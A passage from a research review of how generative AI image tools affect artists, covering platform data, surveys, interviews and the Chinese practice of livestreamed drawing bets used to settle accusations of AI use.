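The 0.49% share is small, and it includes posts whose makers said they had used AI. Over the whole period, only a commenter brought up AI in about 37% of the posts counted. If that proportion was the same in 2022 and 2023, commenters suspected AI use in about 0.18% of picture posts, or one in 550.

If every post carried the same risk, an artist who posted one picture a week for those two years would have had about a one in six chance of receiving at least one such comment. A member who looked at 50 pictures a day and read the comments would have seen such a comment about every 11 days. Many more artists therefore see an accusation than receive one, and seeing one may be enough to make them start recording their work. An earlier analysis of social media posts, cited by Jiang and colleagues, found artists discussing how distrust was growing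 because people suspected their art was AI-generated.

The records also leave out much of what happens to an accused artist. Matatov and colleagues acknowledge that some posts may have disappeared before the archive copied them, although it usually copies posts quickly. An honest artist may delete a picture to escape an argument, and a cheat may delete one after being caught, so the missing posts could make accusations look either more or less accurate than they were. The records also lack private messages, which a moderator can use to ban someone without commenting on the picture. A client who has doubts may simply order from somebody else, which could hurt the artist more than a rude comment would but wouldn't be recorded on Reddit.

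The Reddit data are also three years old, and the rate of accusations today could be much higher or lower.

### Reactions to AI paintings on TikTok

In *AI vs. Human Paintings?* (2024), Wang, Yuan and colleagues compared 207 labeled TikTok posts of AI-generated paintings with 210 posts of paintings by people. They used only slideshows of still pictures, because viewers of an ordinary video may respond to the artist's voice or to the sight of someone painting. Each post had at least 10,000 views, and no more than five came from any one account.

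For every 100 views, the human paintings received an average of 19.8 likes, comments and shares, and the AI paintings received 10.4. Viewers commented on the human paintings almost three times as often as on the AI paintings, but shared the AI paintings almost three times as often. Some may have shared them out of admiration and others to mock them. A program also rated how attractive each painting was, but its scores made no significant difference to how much viewers interacted with the paintings.

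Software also rated each comment as negative (−1), neutral (0) or positive (1). The average was 0.30 for AI paintings and 0.53 for human ones. These averages may be unreliable, because the researchers also report 19,071 negative comments, apparently among the same 42,199 comments on AI paintings. If so, 45% of those comments were negative, and their average could not have been higher than 0.10.

The researchers then grouped the negative comments by topic. About 13%, one of the largest groups, came from people who liked a painting until they noticed the label. One wrote, "the way my smile went away when i noticed its AI". Another 8% or so were about the theft of artists' work.

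That change in attitude resembles the results of the label experiments, but the twofold difference in likes, comments and shares does not measure a label's effect, because TikTok did not assign the labels at random. Many of the human posts came from amateurs, and the researchers noticed that viewers encouraged them even when the pictures were imperfect. A generated picture may get fewer friendly comments partly because there is no learner to encourage. If so, an amateur whom viewers wrongly suspect of using AI could also lose this encouragement.

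### More pictures and less attention on Pixiv

Pixiv, a Japanese site for anime and manga art, has required users since late October 2022 to say whether a picture is AI-generated. Wei and Tyson (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Generated Content on Social Media*, collected all 15.2 million works posted there between January 2022 and early January 2024. About 16% carried the AI tag.

The peak number of new works per week rose by about half between October 2022 and May 2023, from roughly 130,000 to 200,000, but views and comments did not rise as much. AI works received about 20% of views, around eight percentage points below their share of new works, and only 12% of comments. Their share of bookmarks, which users add to save pictures to their own collections, was higher, at 32% in April 2023.

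The number of people who started posting human-made work fell by about 4%, from 69,326 in January–April 2022 to 66,463 in the same months of 2023. It recovered after Pixiv tightened its rules on AI in May 2023. Wei and Tyson had no similar site without AI for comparison, so the fall could have had other causes. It is also small enough to be ordinary variation from year to year. People whose accounts were at least five years old stayed about as active as before.

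The middle of the market changed more than the top. A typical AI work had more views than a typical human one, but at the 99th percentile, which only one work in a hundred exceeds, human works had three times as many views. Wei and Tyson conclude that top artists were not losing their place but that amateurs might suffer.

Accusers sometimes treat rapid uploading as evidence that an artist used AI. In the records, creators uploaded 55% of AI works on the same day as their previous work. But people who drew by hand also did this with 20% of their works, perhaps because they had saved up several finished pictures. Posting two pictures in a day is therefore weak evidence against an artist.

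*Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) has a better comparison, between illustrators and comic artists on Pixiv. The company behind NovelAI released an anime image generator on 3 October 2022. A month later, 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv were AI-generated, but only 4% of new comics were, because the generator could not draw a character the same way from panel to panel. The study covers only artists who had posted before the release, and fewer than 0.5% of them went on to use AI for most of their posts.

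The estimated effect was a 10.1% fall in posting by illustrators, compared with what they would have posted if their output had changed by the same percentage as comic artists'. The fall was 14.3% for illustrators who usually linked to sites where they sold their work, and about 15% for the most productive 1%. The less productive half posted about 7% more, possibly because some of them used AI for sketches or details.

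Illustrations also received about 30% fewer bookmarks than they would have if they had followed the trend for comics. This could be an overestimate if some viewers turned from illustrations to comics and so raised the figure for comics. But the fall was larger for franchises with many AI pictures, such as the video game *Genshin Impact*, so competition clearly played a part. The link between AI pictures and how much illustrators posted was weaker and could be due to chance.

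Artists also changed what they posted. The 15% of illustrators who had relied most on tags that were now common on AI pictures used those tags less often. Kim and colleagues interpret this as an attempt to avoid competition. Artists might also have avoided the tags for fear of looking like AI users, and the records don't distinguish between the two motives.

### Artists who stopped sharing their work

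On 11 November 2022, DeviantArt launched its own image generator, DreamUp, and by default made its users' art available for training AI. It reversed the default two days later, after protests. *Hiding From Generative AI* (Lin, 2024) compared 4,388 digital artists on the site with 559 people who made crafts such as jewellery and dolls. None of them had tagged their work as AI-generated, and the site had featured all of them before 2021.

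After the launch, the digital artists posted 21% fewer works than they would have if they had followed the craft artists' trend. A different statistical model gave a fall of 12%, which could have been due to chance. Some artists had deleted their accounts before Lin collected the data, so the true fall may have been larger.

Lin also followed 1,467 of these artists on Instagram. The digital artists posted about 24% less on DeviantArt but showed no clear change on Instagram, so they probably had not stopped making pictures. Judging by likes and comments, they did not hold back their best work in particular. Lin attributes the drop on DeviantArt to concern about training data. Fear of being accused of using AI fits less well, because it would have given artists reason to post less on Instagram too.

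The study relied on artists to say when they used AI. As a check, Lin looked for labels that DeviantArt adds when a file's hidden data point to a generator. Only four of about eight thousand artists who had not disclosed AI use had work with these labels. The check could miss AI images, since anyone can remove the hidden data by taking a screenshot. Matatov and colleagues cite another study of DeviantArt that found undisclosed AI pictures.

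Huang, Fu and Ghose's *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior* found that creators became less active on the Chinese site Lofter after it launched an image generator, and more active on another Chinese site, Graffiti Kingdom, after it banned AI art. A summary by the Marketing Science Institute puts the fall at more than 15% and describes the rise as temporary. Lin cites a much larger estimate of 40% to 50% for Lofter, from a 2023 paper by the same researchers, so the size of the fall is uncertain. According to NYU Stern's *When Adding is Subtracting* (2026), creators worried most about being replaced, low-quality work and copyright infringement.

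Photographers reacted to AI training in a similar way. After the photo site Unsplash released a dataset for AI research, those whose pictures were in it uploaded about 40% fewer new ones than comparable users, according to Esade's *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on*. They were also more likely to leave the site, though nobody asked them to explain either change.

Artists who hide their work to keep it out of a training set also give up a public record that could help them if they are later accused of using AI.

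### Sales

Artists may post less without earning less. DeviantArt says its creators made $23 million in sales in 2025, twelve times as much as in 2022 (Tubefilter, 2026). The figure comes from a sponsored article and does not show how much went to people who draw by hand.

Better evidence comes from a large stock image marketplace that began accepting labelled AI images in December 2022. It excluded AI images from some markets, partly because of legal worries about brand names. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) compares the markets that allowed AI images with those that did not. The sample covered 3.2 million images and 62,000 artists and producers, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business.

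The abstract of a talk by Goldberg in the Ryan Institute on Complexity's *AI & Innovation Speaker Series* (2026) gives newer estimates. Total sales rose 82%, but sales of images made without AI fell 28%. The number of active artists who did not use AI fell 29%, and they produced 15% fewer images. The average quality of their images rose slightly, so the artists who left had probably been making the weaker ones.

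Buyers could see the labels and many chose the AI images anyway, so these losses did not come from buyers mistaking human work for AI. Goldberg and Lam suggest that labels may help the two kinds of image coexist and should reduce fears of a market for lemons. But the marketplace charges the same price for every image, so suspicion could not have lowered prices there as it does in the lemons example. Its customers are also mostly businesses that need a picture for an article or a website, and they may care less about who made it than someone ordering a portrait of their own character would.

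The Chinese art outsourcing platform studied in *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* is closer to the commission trade. Artists who had registered before the anime generator leaked did not lose their share of orders to newcomers. Some of them may have started using the generator themselves, so this does not show that artists without AI kept their clients. The study suggests that they kept their share because clients ask for repeated changes, which a generator could not handle without an artist in 2022. Asking for changes may also have helped clients judge whether a seller could draw.

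## Surveys of and interviews with artists

Platform records show when artists post less or change their tags, but researchers have to ask artists why. Some artists say they now record themselves drawing because they fear being accused of using AI, and others hide their work so that AI companies cannot train on it. None of the main surveys measures how many artists have been falsely accused. Survey results also differ on how artists feel about AI, largely because the surveys reached different people.

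### Artists who refuse to use AI

Jiang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University tried to verify that the 378 people they surveyed were professional artists. They found 35 of them through flyers at a professional convention and through artists they trusted. The other 343 responded to a form that artists in the first author's network shared on sites such as Bluesky and Discord. They had to provide evidence such as a portfolio before receiving a personal link to the survey. Three-quarters of the respondents made their living mainly from art, and more than half lived in the United States.

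Of these artists, 85% said they never used generative AI in their work, and 88% never used it for images. Almost all (99%) disliked it, and 92% disliked it strongly. Yet 45% came across AI-generated images in their practice every day, and another 25% did so every week. Some had tried the tools. One illustrator experimented with early versions of Midjourney and another generator, NightCafe, but stopped after learning that the companies had used artists' work without permission. Another tried to make still images and short animations but never got usable results.

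If these answers are honest, most accusations against such artists are false. But respondents had identified themselves to the researchers before answering, so anyone who secretly used a generator may have been reluctant to admit it.

Most respondents were pessimistic about their careers. Eighty percent believed they were competing with generative AI, and 57% said they had lost bargaining power, while 6% said they had gained some. On career growth, 77% reported a negative effect and 1% a positive one. Views on the future of their careers were more divided, with 61% negative and 17% positive. Like the illustrator who had gained customers from the spread of AI art, some of the optimists expected customers to keep valuing human-made work. Others thought the disruption would pass, or that they could adapt to it.

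Jiang and colleagues give no percentages for suspicion, which comes up only in open-ended answers. One illustrator, who found that viewers were inspecting art for signs of AI, also described "pressure and anxiety in proving you are a real person now". Another artist, who records the making of most pieces, reported seeing other artists accused, but did not report being accused personally.

A scientific illustrator and concept artist warned that art directors blacklist anyone caught with AI art, and called being caught "a death sentence". The warning does not show how often art directors drop someone on suspicion alone.

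How much an artist has to fear from being suspected of using AI probably depends on the client. One illustrator said that publishers strongly enforced their bans on AI, while advertising clients were more relaxed. Another artist said that most fan conventions ban AI from the areas where artists sell their work. Pressure to use AI came mostly from formal employers. One boss told staff that anyone who wanted a future at the company had to embrace it.

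### Illustrators who receive AI-made briefs

The Association of Illustrators' *AI and the Future of Illustration* (2026) surveyed illustrators in the United Kingdom. Of the 549 who responded, 46% had lost work because a client chose to use AI, according to *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho* (Corrêa de Brito, 2026), an article on a Brazilian comics site. The article gives the rise since 2025 as 14%, which must mean percentage points, because *AI冲击插画行业，英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会* (2026), from the Beijing newspaper 新京报, puts the 2025 figure in the thirties. More than half of the respondents said their income had fallen in the past 12 months, though not necessarily because of AI.

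More than 60% had received a brief or mood board (a collage that sets the look of a job) made with generative AI, and 36% had been hired to copy an AI-generated picture. Comics artists also reported being hired to redraw or refine AI art.

Viewers could easily suspect illustrators who take these jobs, because a hand-drawn copy may keep the original's composition and lighting, and perhaps some of its mistakes. A recording would prove that a person drew every line, but it would not show where the design came from.

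About 98% of respondents wanted AI companies to ask permission before training on protected images, and a similar share supported labels on AI content. If labeling rules covered drawings copied from AI pictures, some of these respondents might have to label their own work.

The survey is a better guide to the kinds of harm illustrators report than to how common those harms are. Its invitation asked people to share an open link with illustrators, agents, teachers and graduates. Before the first question, it listed reduced fees, shorter deadlines and imitation of artists' styles among the effects of AI. People whom AI had not affected were welcome to respond, but they had less reason to spend ten minutes doing so. The invitation also said the association would use the answers in campaigning and in talks with the government. According to Creative Boom's *Brave New World?*, the association had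 already helped publish a report urging the government to act on generative AI. If the association recruited respondents in much the same way in both years, the rise since 2025 is more reliable than the 46% itself, because any bias would have affected both figures.

PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026) reports that about 600 of the roughly 3,000 members of the UK's Association of Photographers took part in a survey, and that 58% of respondents, or about 350 people, had lost work to generative AI. Because most members did not take part, the share among all members could be anywhere from 12%, if no other member had lost work, to 92%, if every other member had.

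The photographers also reported that their income rose 10% over the year. Someone can lose work to AI and still earn more overall, so the number of people who have lost work is a poor measure of how much money they lost. The number of photographs that members showed publicly on their websites fell by 46%. The association thinks this was most likely because members feared that AI companies would copy their work. If so, photographers are showing fewer pictures for the same reason that, according to Lin, digital artists posted less on DeviantArt.

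### Why Adobe's results are so different

Adobe, which makes Photoshop and sells generative AI tools for images, surveyed nearly 2,000 creative professionals and independent creators in the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan for *How Creatives are thinking about AI* (2026). It sorted respondents into four groups by their attitudes to AI and how much they used it.

| Adobe's name for the group | Share of respondents | Use AI daily | Feelings about AI |
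|---|---|---|---|
| AI Champions | 25% | 47% | 85% excited, 14% mostly open |
| Pragmatic Middle | 41% | 25% | 27% excited, 51% mostly open |
| Enthusiastic Converts | 24% | 32% | 58% excited, 36% mostly open |
| Deliberate Skeptics | 10% | 4% | 50% sceptical, 39% against |

Adobe calls the "pragmatic middle" undecided, but 86% of its members said AI had been positive for their work. One of Adobe's headings also calls the group a majority, though its share was 41%.

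The mix of professions in Adobe's survey explains only part of the contrast with Jiang and colleagues. Adobe included graphic designers, photographers and video makers, who were all less cautious than illustrators. But even among illustrators and artists in the United States, 42% were excited about AI, 34% used it daily and only 25% were sceptical or against it. These figures and the 99% who disliked AI in the other survey cannot both be true of illustrators in general.

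Adobe also excluded anyone not at all familiar with AI. This probably made little difference, because most of the artists who responded to Jiang and colleagues saw AI images at least once a week and would have met this requirement.

Recruitment is a better explanation. Suppose that a share d of all illustrators dislike AI, and that they are k times as likely to take part in a survey as the rest. Then

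share of respondents who dislike AI = (d × k) ÷ (d × k + 1 − d).

If 60% of illustrators dislike AI and are five times as likely as the others to take part, they would make up 88% of respondents. To make up 99%, they would have to be 66 times as likely. Having more to complain about is unlikely to have such a large effect. Recruiting through an artist's social network might, if artists who reject AI mostly know others who do. The survey by Jiang and colleagues is therefore best read as describing communities in which rejecting AI is normal. An accusation is also likely to do the most damage in those communities, so the survey is useful evidence about suspicion even if it is a poor guide to the whole profession.

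Adobe's recruitment is harder to judge. Another company did the fieldwork, and Adobe's description of its method leaves out how that company found participants.

The wording of questions and charts matters too. In Adobe's pragmatic middle, 92% believed that AI should not be trained on artists' work without consent, as did 97% of the sceptics. Adobe's chart by profession gives only 48% for illustrators and artists because it counts only those who "strongly agree". A reader comparing this with the 98% in the Association of Illustrators' survey might wrongly conclude that half of the illustrators Adobe surveyed do not mind. Adobe also reports that only 16.5% of illustrators saw AI as a threat to their profession. This figure probably leaves out people who agreed less strongly, since a similar table by years of experience does.

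Results on lost work and lost income also vary widely. The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI* reports a survey by the Freelance League of Japan, in which about 12% of manga artists, illustrators and other creative workers said AI had reduced their income over the past year. Fewer than 3% had lost more than half their income.

| Survey | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
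|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Professional visual artists, mostly in the US | AI has reduced their income | 54% |
| Association of Illustrators | UK illustrators | Lost work because a client chose AI | 46% |
| Association of Photographers | UK photographers | Lost work to generative AI | 58% |
| Freelance League of Japan | Japanese creative workers | AI reduced their income in the past year | 12% |

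The Japanese figure may be low partly because the question covered only one year and asked about income, which can stay the same when an artist loses a single job. Working conditions in Japan may also differ.

The sponsors have opposite interests. Adobe describes its pragmatic middle as "still reachable", as a company might describe possible customers. In Adobe's *Creatives say AI is helping them meet growing demand for content* (2026), a separate survey of more than 400 creative professionals, nearly nine in ten said that generative AI had made their work better. The Association of Illustrators told people that more responses would make the evidence stronger. Either sponsor could get a helpful result without falsifying anything, by choosing what to ask and which answers to put first. University researchers can have commitments too. The first author of the Carnegie Mellon survey is a professional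 illustrator, and the paper urges other researchers to support artists who don't want to use AI.

The polling company Gallup, which neither sells image generators nor represents artists, found that about one in four people in artistic occupations used AI frequently, compared with about one in five workers overall. This suggests that AI use among artists is much more common than the Carnegie Mellon survey implies. But Gallup's figure includes people who use AI to come up with ideas or automate small tasks, so it does not measure how many make pictures with AI.

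Artists agree much more about consent and disclosure than about whether AI is useful. Even among Adobe's Enthusiastic Converts, 68% were concerned about copyright. Jiang and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which many artists saw generative AI as a threat and thought that people should disclose its use.

In Adobe's US results, professionals aged 18 to 24 were the least enthusiastic adults, with 39% excited about AI, compared with 54% of those aged 25 to 34. Some of the young people who avoided AI said that it took work without permission, and others said that they learned by fixing their own mistakes. Young artists are also the least likely to have a portfolio from before 2022, so suspicion may fall heavily on people with little interest in using a generator.

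### The missing count of false accusations

None of these surveys reports what share of artists have been falsely accused of using AI. The share cannot be estimated from the written answers in the Carnegie Mellon survey, because artists who had been accused may not have mentioned it, or from the Reddit counts, because they include accusations that were true.

A useful survey would ask artists whether anyone had claimed in the past year that one of their pictures was AI-generated, and whether they had used AI at any stage of making it. It would also ask whether the claim had led to consequences such as a cancelled order or a ban. Some artists who used AI would deny it, so the researchers could ask a random sample of respondents for sketches or layered files.

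Such a survey would not need to be especially large. If 5% of artists were falsely accused each year, a random sample of 378 would include about 19 of them, and the estimate would have a margin of error of about two percentage points. A random sample would be hard to get, because nobody has a complete list of illustrators, and people who have been accused are more likely to answer a survey about accusations.

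### Call-outs, distinctive styles and time-lapses

Interviews give a better idea of how suspicion works from day to day, though they cannot supply the missing number either. For *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), Taylor, Mire and colleagues interviewed 15 queer artists in the United States between March and May 2024. They recruited on Reddit and Twitter and invited both positive and negative views of AI, but most of the artists who came forward disliked it. Those who gave their ages were between 20 and 33, and the group worked in fields from illustration to crochet. Only one, a game developer, made a living mainly from art.

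The participants had their own ways of spotting AI pictures. Three looked at the hands, for instance by counting the fingers. Generators made more obvious mistakes at the time, but even then a digital fan artist doubted that people could always recognise human work.

People also use supposed signs of AI to accuse others in public. A woman who writes fan fiction and paints said she usually saw AI-generated fan art because someone had reposted it with a list of the features that supposedly gave it away. Reposting shows the picture to people who would not otherwise have seen it and teaches them what to look for. It may also make AI pictures seem more common than they are.

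An illustrator said some of these accusations were false and had seen artists receive replies calling their own work AI. The illustrator thought it was especially frustrating for people whose work had already been "ripped off" to be told it had never been theirs.

The woman who described the reposts also said that friends who made fan art had started drawing in a more distinctive style, or recording time-lapses, to avoid being accused of using AI. This is a second-hand report about an unknown number of friends, but it includes a clear motive, which the records of illustrators changing their tags on Pixiv could not show.

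A time-lapse leaves the picture unchanged and gives others evidence they can examine. Adopting a new style changes the art and may drive away some clients who like the old one. It is also a weaker defence, because a generator can imitate a distinctive style if it has seen enough examples.

One participant, who made textiles, ceramics and prints, had stopped putting work online and now shared it only in person, for fear that a fashion brand would steal the designs and that AI companies would train on them. The participant did not mention accusations of using AI.

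Participants objected most to people who hid their use of AI. The woman whose friends record time-lapses also embroiders. She accepted machine embroidery, even though it is often faster and cheaper, because people who do it are not "trying to pass it off" as handwork. Another participant said a photorealistic image would be just a cool picture if it were a photograph, but amazing if someone had painted it in acrylic. This is close to the effort heuristic, and it helps to explain why undisclosed AI feels like a trick, since the viewer has admired work that nobody did.

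Several participants wanted people to be open about using AI, and three wanted labels on AI-generated images on social media. But their opinions of a picture depended on where in the process the artist had used AI. Taylor and colleagues conclude that a single label may be too crude. They also warn that compulsory proof would take away artists' freedom to keep private how they made a work. That would be a loss for someone whose art explores an identity they have not made public.

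### Painters in China who came to accept AI

Most surveys record artists' opinions only once. *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) followed 17 Chinese digital painters from 2021 to 2025, with a questionnaire and an interview every year. At the start, eleven were professionals working for game studios, publishers or design firms, and six painted as a hobby. In the questionnaire, they rated from 0 to 10 how much they agreed with statements about AI.

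| Year | "I tend to have a positive attitude" to AI in creative work | Copyright and authorship of AI works need clarifying |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2.18 | 7.82 |
| 2022 | 1.20 | 8.40 |
| 2023 | 5.07 | 9.07 |
| 2024 | 8.07 | 9.57 |
| 2025 | 7.57 | 9.57 |

In 2021 the painters treated AI as a toy. "Generative AI" then mostly meant apps for making avatars or copying a style, so the 2021 score covers different tools from the later scores. Attitudes were most negative in 2022, when generated pictures spread across social media and painters called them garbage and soulless. Over the next two years the pictures improved, and the painters started using them for references, backgrounds and rough sketches to discuss with clients. Their worry that AI would make art more uniform fell from 7.40 in 2022 to 2.57 in 2024, but their concern about copyright never fell.

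*Where Does the Human End?* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a second paper, reports the interviews in more detail. It covers the same 17 people, since the ages, education and years of drawing in its table match and many of the quotations are the same. The two papers are therefore one piece of evidence. The first reports that 13 painters took part in 2025, while the second has interviews with 14. The average score of 7.57 supports the second figure, because 14 whole-number ratings can produce that average and 13 cannot. The first paper also lists one painter as having left after 2022 but quotes him from 2025, and some quotations are worded differently in the two papers. The exact words of any one painter are therefore less reliable than the overall pattern.

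Painters dropping out cannot explain the change in attitudes. If the three people missing in 2025 had all given a score of 0, the average would still have been 6.2, far above the 2.18 of 2021. The change may not hold for other painters, because the group was small, had already heard of generative AI in 2021, and was willing to talk about it every year for five years.

Professionals came to accept AI more than hobbyists did, with average ratings close to 8 in 2025 against about 6. Many had little choice. One who disliked AI art said in 2024 that colleagues were already using it, and that it finished in a minute what took ten days by hand. Another said that year that a client had casually asked whether AI was part of the concept sketches, as if it were standard. A studio artist in that position has more reason to fear seeming slow than being suspected of using AI. In the commission community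 that Shen and colleagues studied, by contrast, members expect artists to oppose AI, and an accused artist may have to draw live to prove their skill. Both groups work in China, so the difference probably has more to do with who is paying, and for what, than with the country.

By 2025 the professionals were less enthusiastic. An illustrator who used to finish one concept drawing a week could now make three or four a day for about the same pay, and clients asked for more revisions because the work was faster. Five of the 14 painters interviewed that year reported lower pay, fewer opportunities or unemployment. Six found AI pictures monotonous, and one said they were "too perfect in a way that feels unsettling". Respondents to the AI Art Turing Test were also often suspicious of polished pictures.

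Four of the 14 said their communities had split between people who embraced AI and people who rejected it. One had muted several group chats after growing tired of both sides.

Some painters responded by deciding which parts of a picture they would never leave to AI. One used it for backgrounds, colour references and sometimes rough layouts, but always drew the character's face, because letting AI design it would feel like approving someone else's work. A hobbyist had asked in 2022 what a signature would mean once people could not tell the difference, since "my name used to guarantee originality". By 2025 this painter had settled on sketching by hand, letting AI fill in the base colours, correcting whatever looked wrong, and then painting the final details.

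The hobbyist felt the result was still their own work. A client might agree, or might feel cheated on learning how it was coloured. A recording of the sketch would be evidence of skill, but it would not show the colouring, the one step the client might object to.

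## Livestreamed drawing trials in Chinese art commission communities

In the Chinese community that trades in anime-style commissions, an artist suspected of using AI may have to draw a new picture on a livestream. Other artists and clients watch, then vote on whether the artist used AI for the disputed picture. Members call this an AI duidu, from a Chinese word for a bet, because the accuser and the artist usually both stake money on the result. Accusers win most of these bets. But a livestream can only show how well the artist draws now, which doesn't establish how they made the disputed picture.

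### The people in the study

The fullest account of the practice comes from the interviews by Shen and colleagues. They searched for posts about AI duidus on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media site where many of the bets begin, and messaged the people who had shared them. Seventeen agreed to interviews of about an hour. Eleven had accused an artist, five had been intermediaries (who hold the money and oversee the vote), and only three were accused artists. Two people had been both accuser and intermediary. All 17 were women aged 18 to 32 and belonged to the same community.

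They listed the outcomes of 20 bets, although some of them may have described the same bet. Accusers had won ten and artists none, eight had ended without a verdict, and two were still going on. The study therefore has no first-hand account from an artist whom the voters cleared, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that it may underrepresent such artists' experiences.

### Why members stopped trusting other checks

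Clients in this community pay for an artist's labour as well as a picture. One of the accused artists, who had lost her own bet, still sympathised with clients who feel cheated. She described a client who cannot draw, happily posts the finished picture, and then hears from strangers that it is AI. She said such a client has lost money, feels hurt, and needs some way to find out what happened.

Commission platforms offer some protection. Mihuashi, one of the largest in China, reviews artists before certifying them and uses software to flag pictures that look AI-generated. But participants said platform reviewers usually examine only the finished picture and a few images of it in progress, never the whole process. They had come across suspected AI work by certified artists and in the platforms' featured rankings. One participant thought the checks failed once someone had edited a generated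 picture enough.

Qian's *Prove You're Human* describes a dispute that began when Xiaohongshu marked a commissioned picture by an illustrator known as Shuixing as possibly containing AI. Neither software nor human reviewers could reach a clear verdict, and in October 2025 Shuixing agreed to a bet.

Before AI duidus became common, suspected artists shared their layered files, posted videos of their process or held informal livestreams. The files and videos lost much of their value as evidence because members came to believe that cheats could fake them. 凤凰网's *23万一场的画师生死局，让几万人在线围观* (2026), a commentary on the bets, describes an entirely AI-generated video in which someone seems to sketch and pick colours in a drawing program.

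Some artists drew more suspicion by posting a video. One participant distrusted a recording that began with clean lines instead of a rough draft, and another distrusted one in which the artist changed almost nothing while drafting. These suspicions were reasonable, because someone tracing a generated picture would have little need to draft or correct. But an artist who had sketched on paper first, or who started recording late, could produce the same kind of video.

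A livestream is harder to fake if the accuser names the subject only after the stream starts, because the artist has no time to generate a picture in advance. According to one intermediary, the first of these streams involved no money. A group of people asked an artist to draw live. They later added stakes because an artist could otherwise disappear, and because an artist who turned out to be innocent deserved compensation. Neither side trusted the other to hold the money, so a third person had to hold it.

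### Accusation and challenge

Most people who doubt an artist keep quiet, partly because they fear the artist's fans. Others first discuss the picture with friends or in a private group chat. An accuser who goes public usually lists the details that look wrong. One participant pointed to a braided necklace that broke off where it met a string of beads, and to ornaments that did not match from one place to another. In the post's title, the participant offered to settle the matter with an AI duidu.

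Participants also looked for extra fingers, contradictory lighting, uneven levels of finish within a picture, and differences from the artist's earlier work. One mentioned a layered file in which a highly refined detail had no rough painting underneath. Participants knew that some human artists are falsely accused because their styles resemble AI images. In the tests by Ha and colleagues, professional artists mistakenly flagged many human pictures as AI, so a list of odd details is a weak basis for an accusation even when an artist compiles it.

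Whether an argument turns into a bet often depends on how the artist replies. Several accusers issued a challenge because the artist had been rude or seemed to be stalling. Accused artists also proposed bets surprisingly often, sometimes in reply to the first public warning. Onlookers can infer little from such an offer, because an innocent artist might make it out of anger and a guilty one as a bluff.

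### Rules, stakes and the intermediary

Artists who refuse a challenge look guilty, though one accuser warned against treating a refusal as decisive because "there are plenty of socially anxious artists". Accusers are also under pressure to bet on their claims. Another participant said that someone who calls a picture AI but won't bet on it is defaming the artist.

The two sides negotiate the rules for each bet. Some adapt a template that circulates in the community, and others write nothing down. Participants described rules that changed the day before the stream, during it, and even after the result. One accused artist thought she would win if she finished the drawing by hand, and learned only after losing that this had never been the rule. Another participant researched the cost of having a notary formalise the agreement, and the artist she had accused withdrew.

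Each side often stakes two to three times the artist's usual commission price, and the winner takes both stakes. 凤凰网 reports a normal range of 500 to 2,000 yuan (roughly $70 to $300) and one bet of 230,000 yuan. In some bets the loser owes a public apology instead. Artists sometimes propose a high stake to scare off a challenger, and accusers may lower it to get the artist to accept. High stakes discourage careless accusations, but also those from students who have good evidence and little money.

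The intermediary's duties include holding both stakes, moderating the chat, saving screenshots, preparing the survey and counting the votes. People usually choose someone with experience and a reputation for neutrality, though some participants had done little to check their intermediary.

### Drawing in front of an audience

In seven of the cases participants described, the accuser chose the subject and revealed it only after the stream had started. In some others, the artist picked from several pictures the accuser had prepared. The subject usually resembles the disputed picture in character, angle or style, so voters can compare the two. Most accusers wanted a complete picture, but some thought a sketch or one finished detail would be enough.

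Some artists share only their screen during the livestream, but stricter accusers also require a second camera that films the artist's hands, tablet and desk. In some bets, the artist had to keep the screen dim, because an overexposed image could hide a reference picture beneath the drawing. One accused artist refused to show her hands and surroundings because she found the demand degrading.

The streams have lasted from less than two hours to a whole night. Two hours has become the norm, partly because members thought some of the early streams were inhumane. Audiences have ranged from three people to several thousand. During one stream, viewers asked to see the artist's other hand and wondered whether an AI picture had just appeared in the artist's photo album. Some artists chatted or took song requests, while others turned off the comments because they could not bear to read them.

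### The vote

Voting takes place through an online survey, normally open only to artists and experienced clients. Artists may have to show that a platform has certified them, that they charge a minimum price or that they have enough followers. Clients may have to show payment records. One accuser called Mihuashi's certification "the civil-service exam of artists". But participants admitted that meeting these requirements doesn't guarantee that a voter can recognise AI, and that some clients who had spent a lot on commissions could not.

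Some organisers give artists' votes more weight. *AI对赌直播*, a self-published post on the Chinese site Sina (2026), describes a quiz by an intermediary known as Ziran that tested how well people recognise AI. Artists and clients did well, but more than 40,000 members of the public did much worse. The post is a weak source, but the result agrees with the gap that Ha and colleagues found between artists and other people.

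Voters compare the disputed picture with the live drawing and with images of it in progress. They are supposed to judge technique, such as how the artist builds up a draft, chooses colours and handles difficult details. They also look for habits that carry over from one picture to the other. A repeated mistake can count against the artist. One accuser described someone who exactly reproduced an error from the disputed picture, which she took as a sign of copying. But artists also make habitual mistakes, so the same error could equally suggest that one person drew both pictures.

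Shen and colleagues document two votes. In one, 157 of 202 voters (78%) decided that the artist had used AI. In the other, where each side had staked 800 yuan, 252 of 287 (88%) did. The voters did not form their opinions independently, because they had watched the same performance, often with the same chat running beside it. An artist who drew nervously could have misled most of them at once. In the first case, the accuser had posted the voting survey herself. Accusers and intermediaries sometimes removed hints from the chat or muted viewers who disagreed.

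A close vote may not settle a dispute. In one case, the vote was nearly tied and the intermediary was about to refund both sides when a prominent artist intervened. Several participants described disputes that a prominent artist had effectively decided.

Accounts of the Shuixing bet disagree about whether it was settled. According to Qian, Shuixing completed an illustration on the stream, the accuser remained unconvinced but offered no further evidence, and the dispute faded. 凤凰网 reports that most onlookers believed Shuixing until a well-known artist confirmed that Shuixing had copied an AI picture by hand, and that online abuse had by then driven the intermediary to quit. Both accounts could be true if the artist spoke up later, but one expert's opinion of a drawing cannot confirm how Shuixing made it.

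Artists who lose a trial usually suffer more from the damage to their reputation than from losing the stake. Other members blacklist them, clients stop ordering, and mass complaints can lead to the loss of their platform certification. Some refund earlier clients or delete their accounts.

### Why accusers usually win

One participant guessed that only "maybe ten or twenty" artists had ever cleared their names. Another, who had acted as both accuser and intermediary, thought this was because people rarely challenge an artist whose work has no visible problems. That is plausible, since most people who only have doubts keep quiet, and accusers who bring only strong cases should win often.

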